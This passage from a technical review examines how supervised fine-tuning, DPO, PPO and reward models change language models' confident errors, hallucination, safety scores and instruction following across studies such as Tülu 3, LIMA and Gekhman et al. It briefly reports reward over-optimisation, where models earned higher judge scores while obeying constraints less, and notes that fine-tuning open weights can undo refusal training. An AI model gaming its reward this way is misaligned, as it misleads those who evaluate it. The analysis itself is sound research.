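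The safety results depend heavily on the prompt. Labellers rated continuations of openings from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of texts that vary in how offensive they are, and found the SFT model the least toxic. They also liked its continuations least and thought they fitted the openings worst, and Ouyang and colleagues suggest that it may have written very short or broken text. InstructGPT was less toxic than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respectful output, about equally toxic without that request, and much more toxic when the prompt asked for toxic output. This looks like a gain in steerability, which extended to harmful requests because the team had chosen to let the model comply with them.

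Ouyang and colleagues suspect that two of InstructGPT's faults have different causes. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, the model replied that too many factors are involved to say. The team suspects that this came from its instructions to labellers, which told them to reward humility about what one can know. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, the model offered several theories. The team suspects that this happened because few of the training prompts contained a false premise. Annotation may therefore explain the first fault and data curation the second, but the team tested neither explanation, and PPO would have passed both faults on to the model.

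The team also compared two ways to reverse the drop in scores that PPO caused on public tests, including the reading-comprehension sets SQuAD and DROP. Raising the KL coefficient reduced reward substantially and never fully restored the scores on those two sets. Mixing in pretraining text reversed both losses with little reduction in reward, at least for some settings of the mix. Changing the training data therefore repaired this side effect of PPO better than adjusting the KL coefficient did.

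### Confident errors in Tülu 3

Outsiders can run the same kind of test on Tülu 3 because the Allen Institute published its checkpoints and training data. *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested the base model, Llama 3.1 8B, and the checkpoints after SFT, DPO and RLVR on 22,267 short factual questions. Of these, 12,509 came from PopQA, which was generated from the Wikidata database, and many were about obscure people and things. The other 9,758 came from TriviaQA, which trivia enthusiasts wrote.

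The study counts confident errors. A model writes an answer in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a probability $p_t$. For an answer of $T$ tokens, the confidence is the geometric mean

$$\bar{p}=\Big(\prod_{t=1}^{T}p_t\Big)^{1/T}$$

and an answer is confident if $\bar{p}$ is at least 0.95. Three tokens with probabilities of 0.99, 0.98 and 0.90 give 0.96, which passes. The probability of the whole answer is only 0.87, so "95% confident" overstates how sure the model is.

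| Checkpoint | Confident and wrong | Confident and right | Wrong share of confident answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 63 (0.28%) | 6.49% | 4% |
| SFT | 258 (1.16%) | 13.25% | 8% |
| DPO | 621 (2.79%) | 21.29% | 12% |
| RLVR | 852 (3.83%) | 24.62% | 13% |

Confident errors rose by 789. SFT added 25% of that rise, DPO 46% and RLVR 29%. Confident right answers also rose, which the error count doesn't show. The final model gave about four times as many confident answers as the base model, and the share of them that were wrong was a little over three times as high. Multiplied together, these give the almost fourteen-fold increase in confident errors that Huang and colleagues report.

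The answers that each stage added to the confident group were also wrong more often than those added by the stage before. Subtracting one row from the next gives an error rate for the net addition of about 12% after SFT, 17% after DPO and 24% after RLVR. A user who trusted only confident answers would get many more of them from the final model, but a larger share would be wrong.

DPO added the most confident errors, but SFT increased them by the largest factor, 4.1, compared with 2.4 for DPO and 1.4 for RLVR. Huang and colleagues also measured the entropy of the first token, which is low when the model puts nearly all its probability on one option. It fell from 3.63 to 1.94 over the three stages, with almost half of the fall during SFT. They write that SFT starts the problem and preference training amplifies it. The error counts support that description better than the factors or the entropy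 do.

Huang and colleagues also compared five base models with their developers' own chat versions and found 10 to 35 times as many confident errors in the chat versions. Two annotators checked 500 of these errors and confirmed 493 as false statements, so faulty scoring does not explain the difference. But the standard prompt required an answer containing only the name of the entity. It did not include "I don't know" as an option, even though a model might say that in an ordinary chat, so the counts are not estimates of how often users meet such errors.

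The preprint's numbers are inconsistent. For the Llama 3.1 8B base model, the main results list 38 confident errors, the breakdown by question set adds up to 23, and the stage-by-stage table lists 63. The main results also list 1,406 confident right answers for this model, while the breakdown lists 6,690. Between Meta's base and chat models, accuracy falls from 55.3% to 45.6% in the main results but rises on both question sets in the breakdown. The choice of base error count has little effect on each stage's share of the rise in confident errors (SFT's share is 25% with 63 and 28% with 23), but the overall increase is 14-fold with 63 and 37-fold with 23.

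A second series of checkpoints, from Zephyr, a chat model built on Mistral 7B, shows how answer length can distort this measure. Confident errors went from 186 in the base model to 13 after SFT and 655 after DPO. The drop after SFT is misleading because the SFT model replied in full sentences, so its wrong answers grew from about 3 tokens to about 12. Ordinary words in those sentences, such as "the" and "official", have many alternatives, which lowers the average. When Huang and colleagues lowered the threshold to 0.80, the SFT model had slightly more confident errors than the base model, 1,473 compared with 1,341. Tülu 3 is the better test because its answers stayed at about three tokens.

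### The chat template

The chat template, the set of markers around each turn, may itself make a model sound sure, so part of the effect attributed to the training stages may come from the prompt. Huang and colleagues tested this by giving chat models a bare question with no template, but they used other developers' models and did not repeat the test on the Tülu 3 checkpoints.

| Model | Base, with worked examples | Chat version, with template | Chat version, bare question |
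|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 63 | 1,630 | 864 |
| Llama 3 8B | 18 | 637 | 108 |
| Qwen3 8B | 92 | 924 | 378 |

They conclude that changes in the model's weights, its adjustable numbers, account for most of the increase. Measured by the number of added confident errors, that is barely true for Mistral, where 51% of the increase remains without the template, and false for Qwen3 (34%) and Llama 3 (15%). The conclusion has more support when the increase is measured as a ratio. For Llama 3, training multiplied confident errors by 6.0 on the bare question, and the template multiplied them by another 5.9. For the other two models, the factor for training is clearly larger.

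The test also changes more than the template. The base models' prompt included two worked examples, one about the author of *1984* and one about the capital of France, and an instruction to reply with only a name, all of which were missing from the bare question. The fourth combination, base models with the chat template, was not tested, so it is impossible to tell how much of the template's effect exists only because training taught the model to respond to it.

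### How far DPO goes

Huang and colleagues use DPO's loss to explain its effect. For one comparison the loss is $-\ln\sigma(\beta\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ measures how much further the model has shifted towards the chosen answer than towards the rejected one since training began. The slope of the loss is $-\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$, which approaches zero as $\Delta$ grows but never reaches it. Training can therefore always lower the loss by increasing $\Delta$, even when the model lacks knowledge of the subject. If each pair has only one label, every recorded choice also looks unanimous, which puts no limit on $\Delta$.

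To test this, Mistral's chat model was trained with DPO for ten passes through 3,000 comparisons. It made 1,615 confident errors before training, 1,630 after one pass and 2,409 after eight. Its accuracy fell from 47.6% after the first pass to 43.8% after the eighth. With a cap on the gap, set lower for questions on which the starting model was less certain, it made 1,559 confident errors after eight passes and its accuracy stayed at 47.6%. Ordinary DPO did not produce runaway growth of the gap in Qwen3 8B.

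Unlike the checkpoint counts, this is a controlled comparison, because the starting model and the preference pairs stay the same while the amount of training or the loss changes. It suggests that the number of errors DPO adds, such as the 363 between Tülu 3's SFT and DPO checkpoints, depends on how many preference pairs the developers used, how long they trained and what the model was like beforehand.

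### Constraint following and safety in the last step

*Tulu 3* (2024), the developers' own report, gives steerability and safety results for the step from DPO to RLVR. At 8 billion parameters, RLVR improved the model's scores on IFEval, a benchmark of checkable instructions, and on two mathematics tests, but its average on six safety tests fell from 87.2 to 85.5. At 70 billion parameters, the safety average fell from 89.0 to 88.3.

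The two findings are not equally secure. The team scored the 8B model every 100 training steps and released the checkpoint that did best on IFEval and one of the mathematics tests. This selection makes the improvements on those two tests look somewhat larger than they are. The team didn't use safety scores to choose the checkpoint, so selection doesn't bias the small fall in safety in the same way, though a change of one or two points in a single training run could be chance. Rewarding correct answers in mathematics also does nothing to preserve the model's existing refusals.

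The last training stage has little effect on safety compared with the rest of the recipe. Meta's chat models, trained from the same base models, averaged 75.2 and 76.5 on these tests, 10 to 12 points below the finished Tülu 3 models. Because the two recipes differ at every stage, the gap can't be attributed to any one stage.

For the 8B model, the same step improved constraint following, slightly lowered safety scores and produced 37% more confident errors. Averaging these results into a single "alignment" score would have hidden the differences between them.

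### Why a stage's share is not its contribution

The number of confident errors a training stage adds can depend on its place in the order, so the Tülu 3 counts can't be used to assign a quarter of the responsibility to SFT, almost half to DPO and the rest to RLVR. If SFT always multiplied confident errors by 4 and DPO always multiplied them by 2.5, then starting from 63 errors, SFT would add 189 and DPO would then add 378. If DPO came first, it would add about 95 and SFT would then add about 473. The total would be 630 either way, but whichever stage came second would account for most of the increase. Real effects may not multiply this neatly, and the published checkpoints come in only one order, so they can't show how the effects combine.

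Each stage also uses new data, so comparing checkpoints does not isolate the effect of the training method. Tülu 3's DPO stage switched from imitation to preference training and also added new prompts and answers. Comparing the DPO model with a copy of the SFT model trained to imitate only the preferred answers in that data would have come closer to measuring the method's effect. InstructGPT has the same problem, and its PPO stage also used about 12 times as much computing power as SFT. More passes over the same demonstrations might not have made up the difference, since the team had already made 16. The FLAN and T0 versions are more informative about data because they were trained with the same method. For the effect of the method, the Tülu 2 experiments by Ivison and colleagues are more useful, since they used the same preference comparisons throughout.

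The open checkpoints also don't measure the effect of human feedback. Neither Tülu 3 nor Zephyr used RLHF in the strict sense, since DPO and RLVR took its place. Zephyr's comparisons came from UltraFeedback, which was built from AI feedback. Huang and colleagues partly attribute confident errors to people's preference for assertive answers, but the jump from 13 to 655 in Zephyr happened without human labels. However, they report that their cap also works on HH-RLHF, which contains comparisons by Anthropic's human labellers, so the mechanism may not depend on who labelled the data.

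The training stages also partly overlap. Ouyang and colleagues trained several versions of their SFT model and kept the one that scored highest on the reward model, which was trained on human rankings. Those rankings had therefore already influenced the "before RLHF" model in their comparison, so the gap between it and InstructGPT leaves out part of the rankings' effect.

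## Experiments that vary the data or the algorithm

Researchers can separate the effect of new data from that of a new method by starting several training runs from the same model and changing only the data or only the method.

### A thousand demonstrations

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) changed the demonstrations. They fine-tuned LLaMA 65B, a base model from Meta, on 1,000 examples while other teams were using millions, and they used no preference data or reinforcement learning. They took 750 examples from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit forum for short fiction, wrote 200 themselves, and drew the last 50 from a public collection of language tasks.

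A Stack Exchange answer qualified only if it had a score of at least 10, was between 1,200 and 4,096 characters long, and did not use the first person or refer to other answers. The aim was a wide range of prompts with answers in a uniform style.

Crowdworkers preferred LIMA's answer or saw no clear difference in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, 58% with Google's Bard and 65% with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF. These percentages include ties, and the systems were built on different base models, so the results don't show that good demonstrations beat RLHF. A better-controlled comparison used the same base model, LLaMA 65B, fine-tuned on Alpaca, an automatically generated dataset of 52,000 examples. Crowdworkers tended to prefer LIMA, so its 1,000 selected examples did better than Alpaca's 52,000. However, the test may have favoured LIMA, because team members wrote 230 of the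 300 test prompts. They had been in contact with the colleagues who wrote training prompts, and Zhou and colleagues report that this led to visible similarities in the data.

Smaller experiments on a 7B model suggest which parts of the curation helped. ChatGPT graded the answers for helpfulness on a scale from 1 to 6. Training on 2,000 filtered Stack Exchange answers gave a score 0.5 points higher than training on 2,000 unfiltered ones. It also gave a higher score than training on 2,000 wikiHow articles, which are well written but have much more uniform prompts. Adding more examples without more varied prompts brought sharply diminishing returns. The first comparison does not separate the effect of quality from that of length, since the filter removed every answer under 1,200 characters and ChatGPT may have preferred longer ones. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that Stack Exchange and wikiHow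 may differ in more than the variety of their prompts.

Only 13 of the 1,000 demonstrations dealt with harmful requests. The model responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent, and it did worse when the intent was implicit. Measuring how much the 13 demonstrations contributed to these results would require a comparison with a model trained on only the other 987.

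Zhou and colleagues concluded that a model learns its knowledge and capabilities almost entirely in pretraining, and that later training teaches it which format to use with users. They call this the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis. Their evidence mainly concerns the claim about format, because a crowdworker's preference for an answer is weak evidence of what the model knows.

Later experiments support the claim about knowledge better than the claim about capabilities. In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two base models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on the Tülu 3 demonstrations. Llama then scored 12.1 on MATH, a set of hard mathematics problems, and Qwen scored 36.2. Because the demonstrations were identical, the 24-point gap must come mostly from the base models. But DPO on the Tülu 3 comparisons then raised the MATH scores to 22.7 and 43.1,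 nearly doubling Llama's, while scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, rose by only about one point.

A defender of the hypothesis could reply that the comparisons taught the models to write out their working, which is a matter of format. This reply has some support, since Ivison and colleagues found that their PPO models were far more likely than their DPO models to reason step by step without worked examples to copy. But if "format" includes how a model reasons, almost any gain in skill counts as format, and the hypothesis becomes very hard to refute.

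### Changing only the preference comparisons

Ivison and colleagues studied preference training by changing in turn the preference data, the algorithm, the reward model and the prompts used for PPO. Every run in their main experiments started from Tülu 2 13B, an SFT model built on Meta's Llama 2. They scored the resulting models on 11 benchmarks in six categories.

The first experiment tested DPO on 14 datasets, which ranged from 7,000 to 500,000 comparisons. The model's average score was 56.8 before DPO and between 51.5 and 61.0 afterward, depending on the dataset. Three of the datasets lowered the average. Scores in the categories relevant to this report changed in very different ways.

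| Model | Truthfulness | Safety | Instruction following | Factuality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B base | 32.7 | 32.7 | not given | 52.0 |
| After SFT | 56.6 | 91.8 | 44.2 | 55.4 |
| DPO, Chatbot Arena (2024) | 56.7 | 58.1 | 50.7 | 55.7 |
| DPO, HH-RLHF | 65.6 | 93.1 | 45.4 | 54.7 |
| DPO, UltraFeedback | 69.3 | 91.9 | 52.8 | 55.3 |
| PPO, UltraFeedback | 71.5 | 91.8 | 54.4 | 56.0 |

(The paper gives the base model 32.7 for both truthfulness and safety, so one of the two may be a copying error.)

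**Safety.** Taken at face value, SFT raised safety by 59 points, and the best preference data tested added another 1.3. Comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a public website where volunteers compare chatbots, lowered it by 34 points. In this recipe, the model's safety came from the SFT demonstrations, and the comparisons could reduce it far more than they could improve it.

The score combines two tests, which explains part of this pattern. ToxiGen uses prompts designed to produce hateful text about particular groups, and a classifier counts the toxic continuations. XSTest has 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones that resemble them. The SFT model scored 85.3 on XSTest, so if the category is a plain average of the two tests, about 98% of its ToxiGen answers must have been non-toxic. That left almost no room for improvement on half of the measure. Part of the 59-point gain probably also comes from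 format, because a base model that merely continues text does not tend to refuse.

The XSTest score also combines refusals of safe prompts with compliance with unsafe ones, which a safety measure should report separately. Ivison and colleagues report the F1 score, $2PR/(P+R)$, where $P$ is the share of refusals that were warranted and $R$ is the share of unsafe prompts that the model refused. A model that refuses all 200 unsafe prompts and 70 of the safe ones scores 85, the same as a model that never refuses a safe prompt but complies with 52 unsafe ones.

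Ivison and colleagues suggest, as an explanation for the Chatbot Arena result, that the volunteers generally preferred more toxic answers, but the volunteers may only have disliked refusals. The published averages fit both explanations. If the share of non-toxic text had stayed at 98%, the XSTest score would have had to fall to about 18, which is what a model gets if it refuses 20 of the unsafe prompts and no other prompts.

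**Truthfulness.** The best comparisons raised the TruthfulQA score from 56.6 to 69.3, and PPO on the same data raised it to 71.5. Two trained classifiers judge whether each answer is truthful and whether it is informative, and an answer counts only if it is both. "I don't know" is truthful but uninformative, so a model that stopped inventing facts by abstaining would gain nothing. The questions also target popular misconceptions, whereas many hallucinations concern obscure details that few people have any belief about. The 13-point gain therefore doesn't mean that hallucination fell by 13 points.

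Ivison and colleagues measured factuality with MMLU, and scores stayed within a point across all 14 datasets, so the gain did not come from new knowledge either. This fits the theory that preference training mostly changes which of its possible answers a model gives. Leaked test questions are an unlikely explanation, since the team used a release of UltraFeedback with the TruthfulQA prompts removed.

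Djuhera and colleagues give another reason to be cautious about TruthfulQA scores. They ran DPO on a dataset of only programming problems, and their Llama model's TruthfulQA score rose from 46.8 to 56.2, almost as high as the 56.8 it reached with the general-purpose Tülu 3 comparisons. Its score on ARC, a set of science questions, fell from 55.0 to 45.1. Comparisons between pieces of code can hardly correct popular misconceptions, so a model can improve on TruthfulQA for reasons unrelated to truth. The same data changed the Qwen model's TruthfulQA score by only half a point.

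**Constraint following.** The instruction-following category in the table averages IFEval with two versions of AlpacaEval, in which a language model judges the answers, so a rise may mean that the judge model scored the answers higher. Djuhera and colleagues report IFEval separately. On their Llama model, the Tülu 3 comparisons raised the IFEval score from 72.5 to 80.4, while UltraFeedback lowered it to 71.6 and the code data to 69.9. On the Qwen model, all five datasets they tested raised the score, so a dataset's effect on this kind of steerability depends on the model trained on it.

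### Which property of the data matters

Ivison and colleagues also trained on parts of UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 graded answers from many models. They built three sets of 10,000 comparisons, one with answers from strong models, one from middling models and one from weak models. The average scores after DPO were 57.3, 58.1 and 57.5, so the strength of the models that wrote the answers made little difference.

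They infer that GPT-4's choices between the answers mattered more than the answers did. The experiment supports only the part about the answers, because it never changed who made the choices. The closest it comes to testing the choices is a comparison of two ways to pick the winning answer. Averaging GPT-4's separate grades for different qualities gave scores of 69.3 for truthfulness and 52.8 for instruction following, compared with 67.6 and 51.1 when they used its single overall grade. Changing the grading rule alone therefore raised each score by about 1.7 points.

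Each source of prompts within UltraFeedback gave the best result in at least one category. ShareGPT prompts, for example, gave the best instruction following of any single source but the worst safety.

Truthfulness fell when some datasets were made smaller, which one would not expect from LIMA's result. To compare algorithms, Ivison and colleagues cut the larger datasets to about 61,000 comparisons each. After DPO on all 500,000 Stack Exchange comparisons, truthfulness was 67.4. With 61,000 it was 56.2, slightly below the SFT model. Cutting HH-RLHF from about 159,000 comparisons lowered the score from 65.6 to 60.0, while Nectar, cut from 180,000, stayed at 68. Fewer comparisons also meant fewer training steps, so the losses may come from shorter training rather than the missing examples.

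Djuhera and colleagues updated this work with five newer or still popular datasets and eight SFT models, keeping the training settings fixed. They used 14 benchmarks, none of which measured safety. UltraFeedback, which had performed best in 2024, did worse on average than the Tülu 3 comparisons for all eight models.

They then combined the five datasets into a smaller one. A language model graded every prompt, and a reward model scored both answers in each pair. In four of the five datasets, the chosen answer scored higher than the rejected one in only 70 to 80% of pairs. The team kept the pairs that had good prompts and whose labels agreed with the reward model's scores. The resulting set of 170,000 pairs raised the average slightly but lowered IFEval and coding scores compared with the Tülu 3 data. The team therefore added 17,000 mathematics and coding pairs, and then 3,000 pairs on seeking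 information or reasoning. The final set of 190,000 pairs is 30% smaller than the Tülu 3 set. It raised the average from 54.0 to 56.0 for the Llama model and from 59.6 to 62.1 for the Qwen model.

This usefully shows that choosing data well can help more than adding more of it when the algorithm is held fixed. The gain is probably overstated, because the team decided what to add after looking at scores on the same benchmarks. One of the paper's explanations also relies on a reported rise in information-seeking prompts from 33.4% to 38.7% of the set after the last 3,000 pairs were added, but 3,000 pairs can raise that share by about one point at most. Either the mixture changed in some other way or one of the percentages is wrong.

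### PPO and DPO on the same comparisons

The differences that Ivison and colleagues found between PPO and DPO vary widely by dataset. The last column gives PPO's advantage averaged across all categories.

| Comparisons | Truthfulness, DPO | Truthfulness, PPO | Safety, DPO | Safety, PPO | Average, PPO minus DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 56.2 | 54.2 | 92.0 | 92.6 | +0.6 |
| Chatbot Arena (2023) | 58.5 | 55.8 | 67.3 | 79.4 | +1.2 |
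| HH-RLHF | 60.0 | 58.0 | 93.4 | 92.8 | +0.1 |
| Nectar | 68.1 | 60.1 | 93.3 | 92.6 | +0.3 |
| UltraFeedback | 69.3 | 71.5 | 91.9 | 91.8 | +1.2 |

PPO outscored DPO by 0.7 points on average, with gains of 2.9 points in coding, 2.3 in safety and 1.3 in reasoning. The safety gain comes entirely from the Chatbot Arena comparisons, without which PPO is 0.2 points behind on safety. Training on those comparisons made the models less safe, but PPO preserved more of their existing safety than DPO did.

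Even that may not be due to the algorithm itself. The team tuned the two methods separately and chose a β of 0.01 for DPO and 0.05 for PPO. In theory, the smaller β let DPO fit the volunteers' preferences more closely, so a fair test of the algorithm would need to vary β as well.

The average loss of 2.5 points on truthfulness is also a poor summary, because PPO was 8 points worse with Nectar, between 2 and 3 points worse with three other datasets, and 2.2 points better with UltraFeedback. The algorithm's effect on truthfulness therefore depends on the data, and an experiment with only one of these datasets could have found a large harm or a modest benefit.

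PPO also takes much more compute. A run on UltraFeedback took about three days, compared with nine hours for DPO, and the team did not test how DPO would perform with a similar amount of compute.

*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2026) offers a theory of when RLHF or DPO should perform better. The two methods perform equally well with unlimited data and models flexible enough to represent both the true preferences and the best policy. If the reward model can represent the preferences but the language model is too limited to represent the ideal policy, RLHF has the advantage. It learns the right reward and finds the best policy the language model can represent, whereas DPO fits the language model directly to the comparisons, and the closest fit may not be the policy with the highest reward. If the reward model is the limited one, DPO has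 the advantage because it never uses a reward model.

In theory, a separate reward model can do better than DPO when data is limited. People may judge answers by a small number of features, say $k$ out of the $d$ that a model represents. For a constructed task where the model writes two tokens, Shi and colleagues show that the reward model's error can shrink in proportion to $k\log d/n$ for $n$ comparisons, while DPO's error shrinks no faster than $d/n$. DPO has to learn how each token affects the reward that the rest of the answer is likely to earn. This depends on the starting model as well as on the reward, so a few features are no longer enough to describe it. If 5% of 4,000 features matter, $k\log d$ is about 1,660. Ignoring constants, the reward model would need a little over 40% as many comparisons as DPO for the same error.

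Their experiments agree with these predictions but are small. They used GPT-2 Large, a 774-million-parameter model, and comparisons about safety and general quality. RLHF beat an online form of DPO when they froze half of the language model's layers and used a perfect reward. Online DPO won when they trained only the last part of the reward model and froze none of the language model. These results plausibly explain why PPO's advantage varies, and they imply that whether PPO or DPO is better depends on the setting.

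Online DPO trains on comparisons between answers written by the current model. In the theory, it can outperform both other methods when the reward model and the language model have the same limits, but it cannot make up for a language model that is too limited. It also needs new labels for these answers, so a comparison of online and offline DPO varies the data and labels as well as the timing.

### Better reward models and different prompts

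In their third experiment, Ivison and colleagues kept PPO and changed the reward model. They enlarged it from 13 to 70 billion parameters, expanded its training data from 61,000 to 260,000 comparisons, or did both. They first tested each reward model without training the language model further. Tülu 2 wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and the reward model picked one. Since all the reward models chose from the same 16 answers, any difference in the results came from how they scored those answers.

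This selection raised the IFEval score from 43.4 to between 46.6 and 51.0. It hardly changed the XSTest score, which was 85.3 for the SFT model and between 84.6 and 86.3 with selection. Yet the extra data had raised the smaller reward model's own score from 52 to 86 on a safety test in which it picks the better of two answers. A reward model can therefore become much better at recognising safe answers without making the model it selects from much safer.

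Improvements to the reward model also produced smaller gains, or none, in the language model after PPO training. The larger dataset raised the 13B reward model's score on RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, from 61.0 to 79.8, but the average score of the language model trained with that reward model was slightly lower, at 61.6 instead of 62.2. The larger reward model raised the average to 62.8, mainly by improving school-level mathematics.

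With longer training on the best reward model, scores on AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 is the judge, kept rising over three passes through the prompts. Scores on IFEval, which tests whether answers obey explicit constraints, peaked halfway through the first pass and then fell. The reward model had learned from GPT-4's grades, so further optimisation produced answers that GPT-4 rated higher but that obeyed explicit constraints less often.

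The last factor was the set of prompts that the model answers during PPO training. Using the training questions of a school mathematics benchmark, together with a 70B reward model, raised the score on that benchmark from 46 to 62. A broader mix with extra mathematics and code did not improve overall performance. In one run with a Llama 3 model, it coincided with a drop in the average score from 65.8 to 58.9 and a 10-point drop in truthfulness.

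Ivison and colleagues rank preference data as the most important ingredient, followed by the algorithm, the reward model and the prompts. Their own recipe shows the same order, with gains of 4.2 points from the data, 1.2 from the algorithm and 0.6 from the reward model, and a loss of 0.4 from the prompts. But they tried 14 datasets and only two algorithms, and testing more options tends to produce a wider range of results. Their "data" also includes the labels, so the ranking can't be used to compare data with annotation. The order also varies by outcome, since demonstrations had the largest effect on safety, while the prompts and the reward model mattered a great deal in mathematics.

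In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) report a larger benefit from better reward models. They collected 40 million comparisons from public sources and kept 26 million. In an earlier version of the work, adding 12 million uncurated comparisons did not improve the initial reward model, while adding curated ones kept improving it. After eight rounds of curation, which combined human checks with labelling by language models, the average on reward-model benchmarks was 79.0, compared with 72.2 for the same pool without curation. Adding discarded pairs with the chosen and rejected answers swapped raised the average to 83.0. Many of the original labels must have been consistently wrong, since reversing random labels would teach the model nothing.

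These scores are for reward models, but the team also used some of those models to train chat models. They started from an SFT version of Llama 3.1 8B that averaged 33.2 on four chat benchmarks. Reinforcement learning with an older 8B reward model lowered the average to 31.6, while training with the new 8B reward model raised it to 40.9. The same kind of training could thus help or harm, depending on the comparisons used to train the reward model. Liu and colleagues work for the company that built these reward models. The four benchmarks measure neither truthfulness nor safety, so the result does not contradict the small effects that Ivison and colleagues found on XSTest.

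Liu and colleagues also tested how reliably reward models find bad labels. When the ranking from either of two older reward models conflicted with a label, people agreed with the model's ranking only 57 to 61% of the time. The figure was 92% for the two reward models that the team trained during its curation, used together. Djuhera and colleagues used an off-the-shelf reward model to discard pairs. If its reliability is similar to that of the older models, many of the discarded labels were correct, and part of the improvement Djuhera and colleagues found must come from their other filters.

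### Filtering the pretraining text

Developers can also curate the pretraining data. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that filtering it builds tamper-resistant safeguards into open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

Refusal training leaves dangerous knowledge in the model and makes the model unlikely to state it. Somebody who has the weights can reverse this by fine-tuning the model again, and LIMA's 13 examples suggest that changing refusals may not take much data. If the model never read the dangerous material, there is much less to recover, and an attacker would have to find the missing knowledge and teach it to the model. Keeping that material out of the pretraining data makes particular sense if Zhou and colleagues are right that nearly all of a model's knowledge comes from pretraining.

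By the same reasoning, a filter should do little about harmful requests that need no special knowledge, such as asking for an insulting message, or about dangerous text that a user pastes into the prompt. It also shouldn't change how often a model refuses, so its effect could fail to show up at all on a benchmark like XSTest. It wouldn't show up in Ivison and colleagues' experiments either, because the models in each comparison share one base model, so their estimate of what data contributes to safety covers only the data used after pretraining.

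## Experiments on what causes and reduces hallucination

Schulman argued that SFT teaches a model to guess and that reinforcement learning can teach it to stop. Comparing one SFT model with one reinforcement learning model is a poor test of this, because the two usually differ in more than the algorithm. They may also differ in whether training gave credit for "I don't know" or only for right answers, and in whether the model could have known the answers that earned credit. Several experiments change only one of these factors at a time, or nearly so.

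### Training on facts the model does not know

Studying the effect of unknown facts requires knowing which facts a model lacks. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized base model from Google, on questions generated from Wikidata. They asked each question with ten different sets of four worked examples, and for each set they recorded the model's most probable answer and 16 random samples, giving 170 answers per question.

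They called a fact "unknown" if none of the 170 answers was right, and 36% of the facts were unknown. Another 24% were "highly known", meaning the most probable answer was right with all ten sets. A fact was "maybe known" (23%) if the most probable answer was right with only some sets, and "weakly known" (17%) if the right answer appeared only among the random samples. The sorting seems sound, since none of the five fine-tuned models whose results they broke down by group got more than 3.2% of the unknown test questions right.

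The team then fine-tuned copies of the model on datasets of equal size, in which the share of facts the model didn't already know ranged from 0 to 100%. The test questions were about other facts, so the model had to rely on what it had learned in pretraining. It always gave an answer, so every wrong answer was a hallucination.

The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. Accuracy on a separate set of questions peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the data, when the model had learned most of the known examples and few of the unknown ones. Models trained without the unknown examples scored almost the same at that point, so the unknown examples had done no harm yet. After 50 passes the model had memorised everything, and the unknown examples had become very harmful. Gekhman and colleagues summarise the relation with a regression:

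$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{N} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{N}$$

Here $N$ is the size of the dataset, and the other two numbers are how many known and unknown examples the model has learned so far. If half the dataset is unknown, memorising that half should lower accuracy by about 4.2 points. The measured drop with such a dataset was also 4.2 points, from 43.0% at the best stopping point to 38.8% at the end of training.

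The loss was larger than average on facts the base model had been surest of. A model trained only on unknown facts answered 95.6% of these "highly known" test questions correctly at the best stopping point, but only 55.8% at the end of training.

The model also got worse at types of question that were absent from training, though the damage per unknown example was smaller (3.0 versus 8.3). For example, learning where one thing is located made the model worse at saying who founded another. Gekhman and colleagues take this as a sign that the model had learned, in general, to give answers it has no basis for.

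Surprisingly, training only on maybe-known facts gave higher accuracy (43.6%) than training only on highly known facts (40.5%), mostly because the model did better on maybe-known test questions. Both datasets had the same format, so this is evidence against a strict reading of LIMA's hypothesis that fine-tuning teaches little more than format.

The experiment covers one model and very short answers, and it made 50 training passes, many more than the 16 for InstructGPT. A developer who stops training at the right time may see little of this damage, but the right time is harder to find when the training data mixes many tasks that the model learns at different speeds.

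### What the model does with an unfamiliar question

The falling scores show that the model got worse at questions it could have answered, but not what it does with questions it can't answer, which was Schulman's main concern. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*. According to Gekhman and colleagues' summary, when a fine-tuned model is asked a question it can't answer, it imitates the answers that accompanied unknown examples in its training data. If those answers were specific dates, the model should produce specific dates, and if they were "I don't know", it should say that.

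This supports the premise that demonstrations of unknown facts cause guessing on other questions. It also suggests a remedy within SFT. Gekhman and colleagues tried it on the dataset in which half the examples were unknown, replacing the answer to each unknown example with "I don't know". The percentages below are shares of all test questions, calculated from the reported accuracy on attempted questions and the share of questions attempted.

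| Target for the unknown half | Stopping point | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The real answer | Best | 43.0 | 57.0 | 0 |
| "I don't know" | Best | 36.3 | 22.4 | 41.3 |
| The real answer | 50 passes | 38.8 | 61.2 | 0 |
| "I don't know" | 50 passes | 34.4 | 21.2 | 44.4 |

At the best stopping point, changing the target without any reinforcement learning cut wrong answers by about three fifths and right answers by 6.7 percentage points. The model abstained on 41.3% of the questions and answered about 36% correctly. Abstaining at random at the same rate would have left only about 25% correct, so the model had learned something about which questions it could answer. Its accuracy on attempted questions also stayed at 61.8% however long training continued.

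Other studies cited by Gekhman and colleagues are consistent with this finding. Ghosal and colleagues found that models fine-tuned on well-known facts were more factual than models fine-tuned on obscure ones. Lin and colleagues compared demonstrations that a pretrained model wrote on its own with ones it wrote with access to retrieved documents. Although the second kind contained better information, it made the fine-tuned model less factual, probably because the documents introduced facts the model didn't know. Meta's developers took such findings into account for Llama 3 by aligning its fine-tuning examples with what the model knew from pretraining.

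### Forgotten facts and learned habits

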